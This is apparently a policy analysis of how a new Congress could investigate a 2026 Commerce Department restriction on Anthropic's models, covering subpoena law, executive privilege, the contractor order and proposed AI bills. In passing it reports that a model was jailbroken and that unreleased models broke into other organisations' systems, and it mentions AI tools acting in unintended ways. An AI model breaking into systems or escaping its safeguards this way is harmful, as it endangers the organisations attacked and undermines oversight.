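The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court has inferred the power to investigate from the power to legislate, so a committee needs a legislative purpose.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress may compel people to provide information, because a legislature cannot legislate wisely without it. The case arose when a Senate committee was investigating how the Justice Department had been run under Attorney General Harry Daugherty, and his brother refused to appear. The senators did not need a bill in hand, since Congress could legislate on the department's administration.

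*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited the questions that committees can compel witnesses to answer. John Watkins, a labour organiser, answered the House Un-American Activities Committee's questions about himself but refused to name people who had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".

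White House Counsel Will Scharf, the president's official lawyer, relies on this case. In a November letter to Robert Garcia, the likely House Oversight chair, he quoted *Watkins* as saying that investigations meant only to aggrandise the investigators or punish their targets are "indefensible". According to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), he cited Democrats' "public statements about the indiscriminate issuance of subpoenas" as evidence that they had no legitimate purpose.

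Garcia's public advice to the administration to "lawyer up" does not help him here. But in the same opinion the Court endorsed "probes into departments of the Federal Government to expose corruption, inefficiency or waste", and it held that members' motives alone do not invalidate an inquiry that serves a legislative purpose. An inquiry into the June decisions could easily meet this test. Two bills are already before Congress, one on remote access to controlled technology and one on reviewing models before release, and the case for each depends on how officials have used their existing powers.

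*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) is stricter but narrower. House committees had subpoenaed Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told judges to weigh four considerations when Congress seeks a president's personal information:

- whether the legislative purpose justifies involving the president and his papers, or whether Congress could reasonably get what it needs elsewhere
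- whether the subpoena is any broader than the purpose requires
- how detailed and substantial Congress's evidence of its purpose is
- how heavily the subpoena would burden the president, given that it comes from a rival branch that might gain by it.

*Mazars* should not directly govern a subpoena for Commerce's file, or for Anthropic's copies of its letters, because those are not personal papers. The administration might argue that the same caution applies once a committee asks what Trump himself wrote or said about the controls. A careful chair would satisfy all four *Mazars* considerations anyway, since it takes little effort to name the bills, limit the dates and explain why the public record is inadequate.

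### The export control information clause

Some members of Congress have a right to export-control information without a subpoena. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), part of ECRA, Commerce must give a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" the information it has obtained under the statute or the EAR if the chair or the ranking minority member (the minority party's most senior member on the committee) asks for it. This includes reports and licence applications. The section's secrecy rules give officials no authority to withhold information from Congress.

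The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls, so Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, their senior Democrats, had this right well before the election. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), Scharf told ranking Democrats in November that their demands were not committee requests because they did not yet chair their committees. This may be correct for an ordinary letter, but § 4820(h), which a president signed into law, expressly gives the right to the ranking member.

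The main uncertainty is how much of the June file Commerce "obtained". The word clearly covers whatever Anthropic sent to BIS, including its account of who had received Mythos and any licence applications. It also covers Amazon's report if BIS received a copy while using its export control powers. It applies less clearly to memos BIS wrote itself, such as drafts of Lutnick's letter or the legal advice behind it, so a committee would probably need a subpoena for those. The White House's request to OpenAI also seems not to be covered, because officials are not known to have used export control law to make it.

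A committee and its members may disclose material that a company submitted in confidence only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member can read the file without the majority's consent, but therefore needs a committee majority to release it.

In 2021 Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on House Foreign Affairs, used this statutory power to obtain BIS's licensing figures for suppliers of the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. The committee, which Democrats controlled, voted to release the figures, which showed that BIS had approved over $100 billion in licences in about six months. Warren very probably invoked the same power in July 2026 when she demanded records about chips, since few laws give a ranking member such a right. No member is publicly known to have used it to ask about the order to Anthropic, and none of the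 four who wrote in June led either of the two committees.

The clause contains no penalty for an official who refuses. Members might sue, but their right to sue is uncertain. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let a group of House members sue under a similar law, which entitles any seven members of the Oversight Committee to information from agencies. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. Even so, a written request under § 4820(h) takes little effort, and if Commerce refused, it would be defying a statute, which is more embarrassing than ignoring a letter.

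### Closed sessions and classified annexes

Some of the evidence is properly secret, and Congress has ordinary ways of handling it. A committee can vote to close a hearing when testimony would endanger national security. Members can see classified material because of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. An agency can also answer with an unclassified letter for the public and a classified annex that members read in a secure room, as the five senators suggested in August.

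The split would work well for the questions about June. Lutnick could state publicly when officials tested Fable 5, who tested it and whether they also tested GPT-5.5, and put the prompts and results in an annex. Officials might put everything in the annex, so members could ask them to mark each paragraph separately, as is normal for classified documents. Officials would then have less reason to withhold the date of a meeting because of a dispute over one test result.

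The Constitution prevents anyone from suing a member of Congress over what he says in a committee or on the floor, even if he reads out a company's trade secret. Committees still have a practical reason to guard company secrets, since companies whose secrets leak will resist the next request. But a developer's lawyers would be sensible to negotiate terms before handing over anything that describes an unpatched flaw.

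### Executive privilege

Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to withhold certain executive-branch communications from Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) but ordered Nixon to surrender his tapes for a criminal trial, so a strong enough need can override it.

Courts give the most protection to communications in which a president or his close White House advisers discuss his decisions. Debates within an agency, such as one between two Commerce lawyers over a draft letter, get weaker protection, which generally covers opinions and advice but not facts. That protection may not apply when there is evidence of misconduct.

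The strength of the claim over the June file therefore depends on who made the decision. If officials sent Trump a memo asking him to authorise the controls, that memo would probably get the stronger protection. If Lutnick decided under his own statutory powers, most of the file would get only the weaker protection. The administration can't easily argue both that this was an ordinary Commerce decision and that the records of it belong to the president.

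In August the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) extended the claim of executive privilege to people outside government. Its *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) concluded that privilege can cover communications with a private adviser if they are confidential, relate to official presidential decision-making, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers. No court has directly tested this. Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who worked at OLC under President Obama, said in CNN's *Trump DOJ formally stakes out bold claim that presidential advisers outside government* (2026) that the opinion was "not inconsistent with past positions" but that the office had never stated this view publicly because it knew how extreme it would seem. According to Crowell & Moring, the scholars who doubt the opinion include a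 Republican former head of OLC.

Amazon would fit this theory better than Anthropic would. Amazon warned Bessent about Fable 5, and its spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel", which a government lawyer could cite as strong evidence that the company was acting as an adviser. Anthropic was the company under restriction and was bargaining to get its product back, so it would be hard to describe it as advising the president.

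### The White House's November measures

#### Approval before testimony

On 16 November Scharf told agencies to get approval from his office and the White House Office of Legislative Affairs before any employee agrees to appear before a congressional committee. He called this an "established White House consultation process". A White House official told Caputo that the rule ensures that "reasonable requests are respected" while the administration rejects baseless ones.

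Presidents have good reason to coordinate testimony, since otherwise two agencies might give Congress contradictory positions or a junior official might reveal something classified. But IBTimes UK points out that the memo set no timetable for approval and gave employees no instructions for when a subpoena's deadline arrives first. The White House could therefore block a witness by not answering a request for approval, without claiming privilege or giving a reason that a court could examine.

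The rule applies to current staff. The Commerce testing centre has lost two directors since April, so whoever ran it when officials acted against Fable 5 may no longer work for the government and might not need approval. The president could still claim privilege over parts of a former official's testimony, but he would have to assert it. Current staff have some protection if they contact Congress themselves. According to Crowell & Moring, annual spending laws bar paying the salary of any official who prevents a federal employee from communicating directly with Congress about agency matters.

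#### The order to contractors

Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Section 2 requires federal contractors and subcontractors to "immediately" notify the White House and their contracting agency of any pending or future congressional request about their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has determined are privileged. Under section 4, agencies must consider punishing a company that fails to comply, for example by ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

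The order applies to many companies. ABC News cites a count of roughly 100,000 federal contractors, excluding subcontractors. Most of the companies involved in the June events are contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing across the government. Anthropic's status is now less certain because of its dispute with the Pentagon. But federal agencies were among the customers that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and if they buy it through another company, Anthropic may count as a subcontractor.

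Lawyers who advise contractors have found much to question:

- **Export licensing.** Arnold & Porter asks whether the order covers communications unrelated to a contract, such as those about export licences, according to MeriTalk.
- **The kind of request.** The order does not define a "congressional request". Arnold & Porter thinks it could include letters from minority members, which OLC believes the government itself has no duty to answer.
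- **Who can claim privilege.** When the appeals court in Washington upheld Navarro's conviction, it held that the power to withhold information under executive privilege belongs to the president "and no one else". Crowell & Moring warns that a company could get into legal trouble by relying on an agency's word.
- **Time.** Snell & Wilmer, also cited by MeriTalk, notes that officials have no deadline for reviewing a request, so companies may hold back documents while they wait.

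The export licensing question matters most for AI releases. Anthropic dealt with Commerce in June as an exporter, not as a supplier. The words "communications or work" seem broad enough to cover a company's dealings in either role. But Trump based the order partly on a law about efficient government purchasing, and a company's letters about an export control seem unlikely to affect what the government pays for software. The narrower reading seems better, but few companies will want to risk losing a contract to test it.

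The order also covers less than some headlines implied. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* says that companies may have to withhold privileged "communications", not every record related to federal work. That instruction would not cover Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 unless they revealed a privileged exchange.

Critics have gone further than the law firms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Representative Jamie Raskin, who is due to chair the House Judiciary Committee, compared it to an office memo with no force in federal law. He is right that the order cannot cancel a subpoena, but it can still intimidate a company that values its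 contracts more than good relations with a committee.

Much depends on guidance from the White House budget office. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), dated 30 November, explains that the order took effect immediately but relies on agencies to impose its terms on contractors, and that the guidance has no deadline. Crowell & Moring expects lawsuits.

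### A subpoena for Anthropic's correspondence with Commerce

Suppose that in February 2027 a House committee asks Anthropic for its correspondence with Commerce from April to June 2026. The company's lawyers would first have to decide whether the order of 20 November applies. They would probably notify the White House to be safe, since doing so takes little effort and staying silent could lose the company contracts. Officials would then learn which months and people interested the committee before it had seen any documents.

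The White House would review the correspondence and might tell Anthropic to withhold some of it. Its claim of executive privilege would be weak for Lutnick's letters of 12, 26 and 30 June, because they were decisions sent to the company they affected and reporters have already quoted them. Anthropic's own offers to Commerce would also be hard to call presidential advice. The White House would have its best claim over an email in which an official described what Trump or Bessent wanted, but the official chose to tell the other side in a dispute. The administration has a much stronger claim over memos that never left the government.

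Officials have also weakened their case for withholding evidence by talking to reporters. In 2016 a judge ordered the Justice Department to give Congress documents about Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun smuggling, partly because the department had already published much about the same discussions. Anonymous accounts of the calls on 12 June would weaken the case less because they are not official publications, but Lutnick's and Kessler's public statements might weaken it somewhat.

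If Anthropic said in March that it was waiting for instructions, the chair could issue a subpoena. The company would then risk contempt if it refused and lost contracts if it complied. Given the Navarro ruling, it could ask for a written claim of executive privilege from the president and give the committee everything else, along with a log of the date, sender and recipients of each withheld document. The log alone might show whether anyone at Commerce wrote to Anthropic just before the launch of Fable 5, which bears on whether the government approved the launch.

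In the closest precedent, from 1976, a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court in Washington twice declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate, partly over how many unedited documents congressional staff could inspect. They settled in 1978.

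A similar compromise is the most likely outcome for Anthropic. Committee staff might read the full correspondence at the Commerce Department and take copies with the passages on test methods removed. That would meet most of the committee's needs, because its main questions concern dates, demands and conditions. Officials have less reason to compromise if they think they can win just by delaying.

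If talks failed, the House could vote Anthropic in contempt by early summer. The Justice Department would almost certainly not prosecute a company for following the president's instructions, so the House would have to sue. Its right to do so is unsettled. In 2020 an appeals court panel ruled that the House needed a statute authorising such lawsuits, but the full court then set that ruling aside.

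| Dispute | What Congress wanted | From subpoena to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1976 | FBI letters held by a company | About two years, settled |
| Harriet Miers, 2007 | Testimony from a former White House counsel on the firing of US attorneys | About two years, settled |
| Fast and Furious, 2011 | Justice Department documents | More than seven years, settled |
| Don McGahn, 2019 | Testimony from a former White House counsel on the Russia investigation | About two years, settled |
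| Mazars, 2019 | Trump's financial records, held by his accountants | More than three years, settled |
| Backpage, 2015 | A website's records on how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking | About ten months, by court order |

If a subpoena issued in March 2027 took as long to resolve as the McGahn case, the committee would get an answer in March 2029. By then Trump would have left office, and the subpoena would have expired when the 120th Congress ended that January.

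The Backpage case was quicker because a law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. The law covers private companies but excludes most disputes with executive officials, so the Senate could pursue Anthropic's copies more directly than Lutnick's, and more directly than the House could. A case about Anthropic could still be slower than the Backpage case, because no president was trying to protect Backpage and the Justice Department could intervene, as it did over AT&T.

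A committee in either chamber would be wise to start with the records that are hardest to call privileged. Its chair could use § 4820(h) in January to request what Anthropic gave BIS, ask the company for Lutnick's letters, and hold off on requesting the memos to Trump until the committee knows what information it still lacks.

### The case for confidentiality

The administration argues that officials will not be frank if Congress may read what they say or write. FedScoop quotes the order's warning that agencies would be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors", and that this would damage important programmes. OLC similarly argues that the president cannot make good decisions on technical subjects if he can take confidential advice only from government employees.

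Few people in government understand frontier models as well as their developers do. If a developer finds that its model can break into a water system, officials want to know immediately and in detail. But an engineer who expects a committee to publish her email may telephone instead, or describe the flaw so cautiously that nobody acts on it. The government can also fairly complain that it can't claim privilege over a document if it learns of the request only after the company has handed the document over.

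These reasons justify closed sessions, redactions and a short period for officials to review documents, but not the order's penalties or its lack of a deadline. Officials could address the concern about timing by promising to review a request within, say, ten days. Instead, the order lets them wait indefinitely, while a company that answers Congress on its own risks its contracts.

The argument about candour also depends on the company helping the government. But when Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, officials were using power over the company that Congress had given them. If the president could keep such an exchange secret because the company also holds a federal contract, Congress could learn less about how the government regulated a developer as the government bought more of that developer's software.

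The order allows Congress to seek information only for a "valid legislative purpose that does not intrude on core Executive functions". Courts accept that Congress cannot investigate matters the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as pardons, but export control is not one of them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Lutnick could restrict Fable 5 only because Congress had delegated some of that power to his department.

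## How could the Congress that meets in January 2027 take up the subject?

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats large majorities in both chambers of Congress. They will hold 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*, and runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will fill the other two. The House majority is the party's largest since 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026).

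Democrats go from 47 Senate seats to 56, leaving Republicans with 44. Democrat Mary Peltola won the last undecided race, in Alaska, according to NPR's *These are the races in the House that haven't been called yet* (2026). Smith and Worcester (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* that Chuck Schumer will become majority leader when the new Congress meets on 3 January.

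### What lapses with the 119th Congress

Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. This will probably happen to every bill on AI releases described so far. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, will also die unless the Senate passes it in the next few weeks.

The new Congress may well revive the bill to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips over the internet. That bill could also strengthen the Commerce Department's claim to authority over AI models. The weakest part of Lutnick's legal case in June was the idea that using a model remotely counts as an export, and a law on remote access might provide a legal basis for it.

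House subpoenas expire too, because each newly elected House is legally a new body. The Senate continues from one Congress to the next, since only a third of its seats are up at each election, and the Supreme Court relied on this in *McGrain v. Daugherty* when it refused to treat a Senate inquiry from an earlier Congress as over. No committee is known to have issued a subpoena about the June decisions, so the expiry will have little effect in January 2027. It will matter in January 2029 if a House committee is still in court over a subpoena. The next House could continue such a case by authorising its committee to pursue it, as the House did in 2009 with its lawsuit over Harriet Miers's testimony.

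The June and August letters had no legal force, so the end of the current Congress will not change their status. A new chair could send the same questions on committee letterhead on 4 January, and the executive branch accepts that it owes committee chairs a response. Records that committees already hold will also remain available. If Lutnick gives his interview about Nvidia on 17 December, Senate Banking's new leaders will have the transcript.

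### What the expected chairs have promised

No expected committee chair is known to have named AI release decisions as a priority. Several have promised aggressive oversight and some have promised to look at AI, but neither promise covers how officials decided who could use Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

Robert Garcia, in line to lead House Oversight, has listed four areas for investigation without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’*. Jamie Raskin, in line to lead House Judiciary, has talked mainly about corruption. Richard Blumenthal, the expected head of investigations for the Senate's homeland security committee, gave his list in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. It included cryptocurrency deals, donations to Trump's ballroom, and control of SpaceX's Starshield satellites, but he did not mention AI models.

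The members closest to AI policy have mostly talked about companies. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In October she and other senior House Democrats asked five developers about their security practices and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways. They also asked for reports of new incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, which forecasts hearings on safety incidents, model testing, competition and data practices from early 2027. A hearing on model testing could easily cover the government's own tests, though nobody has promised that it will.

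Two expected chairs have raised the subject. In their letter of 3 August, Mark Warner and other senators asked how officials decide to restrict a model. Gregory Meeks complained in July about policy made through private letters to individual companies. Both men were in the minority at the time, and neither has said he will hold hearings on it.

Each standing House committee has to submit an oversight plan to the Oversight Committee, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. If the Foreign Affairs plan, due in early 2027, mentions export controls on AI models, that would be stronger evidence that the committee intends to take up the subject than interviews about accountability.

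### Which committee could examine what

No chair takes office before 3 January. In the House, a party panel recommends names, the Democratic members vote, and the full House confirms the list. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) names several likely chairs, but an automated newsroom produced the article. Meeks and Sheldon Whitehouse are named only there, so those two names deserve some caution, though both would be unsurprising. CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* reports that Elizabeth Warren is expected to chair Banking. Warner is only a possible chair of Senate Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

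| Committee | Expected chair | Part it could examine |
|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | Lutnick's three letters, the BIS file, and what Commerce thinks an export is |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | The same powers, and why Commerce used them so differently on chips |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren is seeking the post | What the testing centre found before 12 June, and whether the White House can change its findings |
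| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | The testing centre's budget, leadership and standards |
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | The White House's request to OpenAI, and who chose the trusted partners |
| Senate Homeland Security | Unclear; Richard Blumenthal for investigations | Coordination between agencies, and the role of Gold Eagle |
| House Homeland Security | Unclear | Whether losing Mythos 5 delayed repairs to critical infrastructure |
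| House Intelligence | Unclear; Jim Himes is now its senior Democrat | The NSA's classified tests and the suspected Chinese access |
| Senate Intelligence | Possibly Mark Warner | The same evidence, and the threshold for a covered model |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Whether officials coerced OpenAI, and why courts can review so little |
| Senate Judiciary | Sheldon Whitehouse | Court review of emergency restrictions |

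House Armed Services, probably under Adam Smith, would be the natural place to ask about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic and Emil Michael's threats.

Committees whose chairs have little interest in the subject may have members who care about it. Garcia's committee includes Greg Casar, Ro Khanna and Suhas Subramanyam, who have all worked on AI bills. Ted Lieu, who signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Pramila Jayapal, who questioned Kessler about it, both sit on Judiciary. If these members keep their committee seats, one of them could do much of the work in a subcommittee while the chair pursues something else.

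### A select committee or separate inquiries

Separate inquiries by the eleven committees on the list could waste a lot of time, because each would ask Anthropic for the same emails. Kessler could again refer questions to the testing centre, and the centre's director could refer them back. A developer that wanted to delay could also truthfully say that it was still answering another committee.

A select committee on AI could call all of these people together. The House can create one by a simple majority, and the rules it adopts in January would be a natural place to do so. But the committee would need members, staff, clearances and a budget before it could question witnesses. Most select committees also can't send a bill to the floor, so the standing committees would have to take up its recommendations. And a committee covering all of AI might spend its first year on other subjects, such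 as data centres and rogue agents.

A joint committee of the House and Senate would also avoid duplication between the chambers. But both chambers would have to agree on its mandate, and a dispute among its members could stall the only inquiry.

The Iran–Contra investigation is an encouraging precedent. In November 1986, just after Democrats won the Senate, the public learned that Reagan's officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Each chamber created a select committee in January 1987, and the two committees held joint hearings from May to August and published a joint report in November. They reviewed more than 300,000 documents, and three Republican senators signed the majority's report. But that scandal dominated the news for months, and congressional leaders are unlikely to commit similar resources to investigating 18 days of export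 controls.

A joint investigation by existing committees would be easier to set up than a select committee and would probably work better. In 2019, during Trump's first impeachment, three House committees took depositions together and shared one set of transcripts. Here, Foreign Affairs could lead on the order to Anthropic, Science on the tests, and Oversight on the request to OpenAI, while Intelligence handled the secret evidence. The chairs would keep their jurisdictions, which should reduce the resistance that a select committee faces. They would have to get along, however, and Foreign Affairs could release confidential export records only after its own vote, so the committees would need to agree early on rules for sharing them.

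### A workable sequence

An inquiry could proceed in seven steps, each of which relies on the one before.

1. In early January, the chairs send preservation letters to Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA, the White House, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Phone logs and text messages are the likeliest records to disappear. Anthropic should also keep Fable 5 as it ran on 12 June, with its original filters, because otherwise nobody can repeat Amazon's test. The letters need no earlier step, and members could send them before they take over.

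2. The replies should show who holds which records, so that the document requests can name people and dates. The committees would want the testing centre's dated results, Amazon's report, the successive lists of GPT-5.6 partners and the August framework. They could add the risk study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned, since the force's 120 days end in mid-February. If Commerce stalls, the Senate majority can hold up the president's nominees.

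3. Staff interviews come after the documents because people remember a phone call more carefully when the questioner has the notes. Staff could start with the testers and the BIS officials who drafted the letter, along with former directors of the testing centre. They would leave Bessent and Amodei until last, when they know exactly where the accounts of 12 June conflict.

4. The interviews should reveal which claims depend on secret evidence and who gathered it. Members can then hear those people in a closed session. It should end with a short unclassified summary that the agencies have cleared, for example stating whether anyone tested GPT-5.5 before Commerce acted. Without one, an official at a public hearing could avoid almost any hard question by calling the answer classified.

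5. Public hearings use the summary and the transcripts. Independent testers should go first, ideally after repeating Amazon's technique on the preserved model. Developers would follow, and officials would testify last. If officials went first, they could describe the danger before members had anything to compare it with.

6. The committees write a report from the testimony, with the disputed points marked as disputed. Minority members can add their own views.

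7. Legislation follows from the findings. If the tests that mattered took four days, a 30-day review is hard to justify. If Lutnick signed his letter without a test result in hand, a statute could require one within a few days of any emergency order.

If the investigation moved at the pace of Iran–Contra, its report would come out in late 2027, leaving Congress 2028, a presidential election year, to pass a bill. Disputes over privilege could make it much slower. If officials refused to appear, the committees could still hear from developers, former officials and testers, whose testimony would give them a good account of what happened but not of why it happened.

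The hearings may also get results without a law. The White House could publish the framework's procedures to avoid having to send Michael Kratsios to explain why they are still unpublished.

### What would make it useful to both parties

Republicans will be badly outnumbered on these committees, because committee seats roughly follow seats in the chamber. Democrats could run the inquiry without them, but that would be a mistake if they want a statute, since they would need Republican votes to pass it in the Senate, even before any veto.

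The simplest way to involve Republicans is to ask questions they already want answered. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs House Homeland Security until January, said in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* that cyber defenders must be able to use advanced AI to fix vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them. The June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, so he has a reason to ask how that affected their work. Josh Hawley wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. He might care more about whether Anthropic told officials who was using Mythos, and in a fair inquiry, members would press the company on that as hard as they pressed Lutnick on the law.

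Some procedural steps would help too. The June letter to Lutnick, which members of both parties signed, would make a good first document request. The majority could give both parties' staff the same records on the same day with little disadvantage to itself. Members could also agree to examine Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as an earlier case of a president stretching an old law to cover AI. Republicans would find it easier to criticise the practice if the examples came from presidents of both parties.

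An inquiry that established who decided, when and on what evidence would be harder for Republicans to dismiss, and at least as damaging if officials did act out of spite. Some Democrats will still see it as letting Trump off lightly.

### The bills and proposals compared

Hearings could lead Congress to create a new power to restrict models, to limit existing powers, or to do both. The 2026 bills would mostly create new powers.

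| Proposal | When it would apply | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Jay Obernolte introduced it in June; 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents | The Homeland Security Secretary, by shutdown order | In the House; Ted Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
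| Center for American Progress | A model poses a serious risk | The president, temporarily, with courts and perhaps Congress as a check | Recommendations without a bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce licenses exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries | Congress could block the licence by joint resolution | House Foreign Affairs approved it 42–2 in January |

The FRONTIER Act would also make developers report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. According to Crowell & Moring, emergency orders under the Act could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. That power goes further than anything Commerce did in June, and it makes sense after unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer.

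"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a high standard, and on the public evidence the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have met it. How much the standard limited the Secretary would depend largely on whether the Secretary had to show the risk to anyone, and this is the point on which hearings could most improve the bill. If Commerce acted on a phone call and somebody else's report, members may want its Secretary to produce a test result before, or soon after, using a much larger power.

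The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only after a system has caused harm. The Homeland Security Secretary could not have used it against Fable 5, since nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused an incident. The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Anthropic already had that ability in June, but it had no way to cut off only foreign users. Requiring companies to be able to restrict a model selectively might have been more useful. The ability to shut a system down also does not make it possible to recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

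The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts and asks for more safeguards. It would accept a clear, temporary presidential power to restrict models if the law also required disclosure and gave companies access to the courts. Its most important condition is that these protections apply "regardless of the authority used", including to restrictions on open models.

Without that condition, the rest might achieve little. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a demanding standard and a quick appeal to a judge, a future Secretary who could not meet the standard could still send an "is informed" letter under ECRA, which requires no catastrophe and allows almost no court review. A carefully written statute would make its procedure the only way to restrict a model's release, or would at least let courts review such letters when they concern AI models.

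Other Democrats would focus more on testing before release. Cantwell's framework calls for enforceable federal standards and independent audits, and Warner has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the testing centre's parent agency. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wants independent experts to evaluate leading models. These proposals could reduce the need for emergency orders, because people outside the company would have examined a model's safeguards before its release.

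### Why the president gets a say in any override

Although the AI OVERWATCH Act is about chips, it is the closest template for the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests. It would give Congress 30 days to review a licence before exports begin. The 42–2 vote shows that members of both parties will claim a role in individual export decisions, at least when they think the administration is too soft on China.

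Only a joint resolution would work. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered an immigration law that let either chamber cancel the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. Officials had let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay after his student visa ran out, and the House alone voted to deport him. The Court held that the vote was legislative because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. The Constitution therefore required both chambers to pass the same text and present it to the president to sign or veto. Soon afterwards, the Court upheld a ruling against a veto by both chambers that bypassed the president.

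If Congress cancelled a restriction on an AI model, it would change Anthropic's legal rights, just as the House vote changed Chadha's. The measure would therefore have to go to the president whose officials had imposed the restriction, and he would presumably veto it.

Overriding that veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. In the House, united Democrats would need 30 Republicans if they lose both Louisiana runoffs and 28 if they win both. In the Senate they would need 11. The Senate is the harder chamber because they would need a quarter of its Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House.

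Congress has had a similar power over foreign arms sales for decades but has never used it to stop a sale over a president's objection. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Reagan on missiles for Saudi Arabia. Congress would probably use an override for AI models just as rarely. Its main value would be in forcing officials to give notice and in producing a recorded vote.

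Congress could get a stronger check by making restrictions expire unless it passes a law to extend them. A statute could let officials restrict a model for, say, 30 days. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because the time limit would be part of the original statute. The House could then end a restriction by not passing an extension. But Congress often fails to act, so justified restrictions could also lapse. Letting a judge grant extensions would be a sensible backstop.

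#### Passing the statute in the first place

The same arithmetic applies to any bill Trump opposes, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. After the election he said Democrats could send him 50 great bills and he would return them with "a nice stamp veto", according to the Los Angeles Times. He also said he didn't want to spend two years vetoing everything.

Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to vote in favor even if all the Democrats did. Schumer has mentioned reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster, but it is meant for taxes and spending and would be a poor fit for rules on releasing models. The president could veto a bill passed either way.

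Attaching the rules to a bill that has to pass is more promising. In a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, said that Democrats could try this and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". The annual defence bill would be an obvious choice. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. Limits on Commerce's letters might also attract Republicans who would not vote for a new regulator.

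### Could a statute entrench licensing?

People who dislike de facto licensing have good reason to fear a law about it. The present system is improvised and depends on a secret framework, a legal theory that might not survive in court, and an executive order that the next president can revoke in a day. A statute would give the power to restrict models a budget, a staff and a firm legal basis. Officials who receive an emergency power tend to declare more emergencies. Large developers would adapt to the procedure and might come to like it, since smaller competitors would find it harder to afford.

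The new majority makes this worry more serious. Democrats disagree about licensing, and National Law Review notes that one proposal would require AI companies to get a federal charter, similar to a bank charter. A bill introduced to limit Lutnick's power could come out of committee as a bill to create a permit system.

The reply is that companies are already subject to this power, and a developer that received a letter tomorrow would have little chance of defeating it in court. Waiting for a better president would not solve the problem, because the Export Control Reform Act would remain in force and the next president may like it just as much. A narrow power with a time limit and review by a judge would leave developers freer than they are now.

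This reply is convincing only if the statute replaces the existing powers. A statute that added an emergency order but left ECRA unchanged would give officials two ways to stop a model, and the critics would be right to oppose it. An expiry date would also help, because Congress would have to look at how officials had used the power before renewing it.

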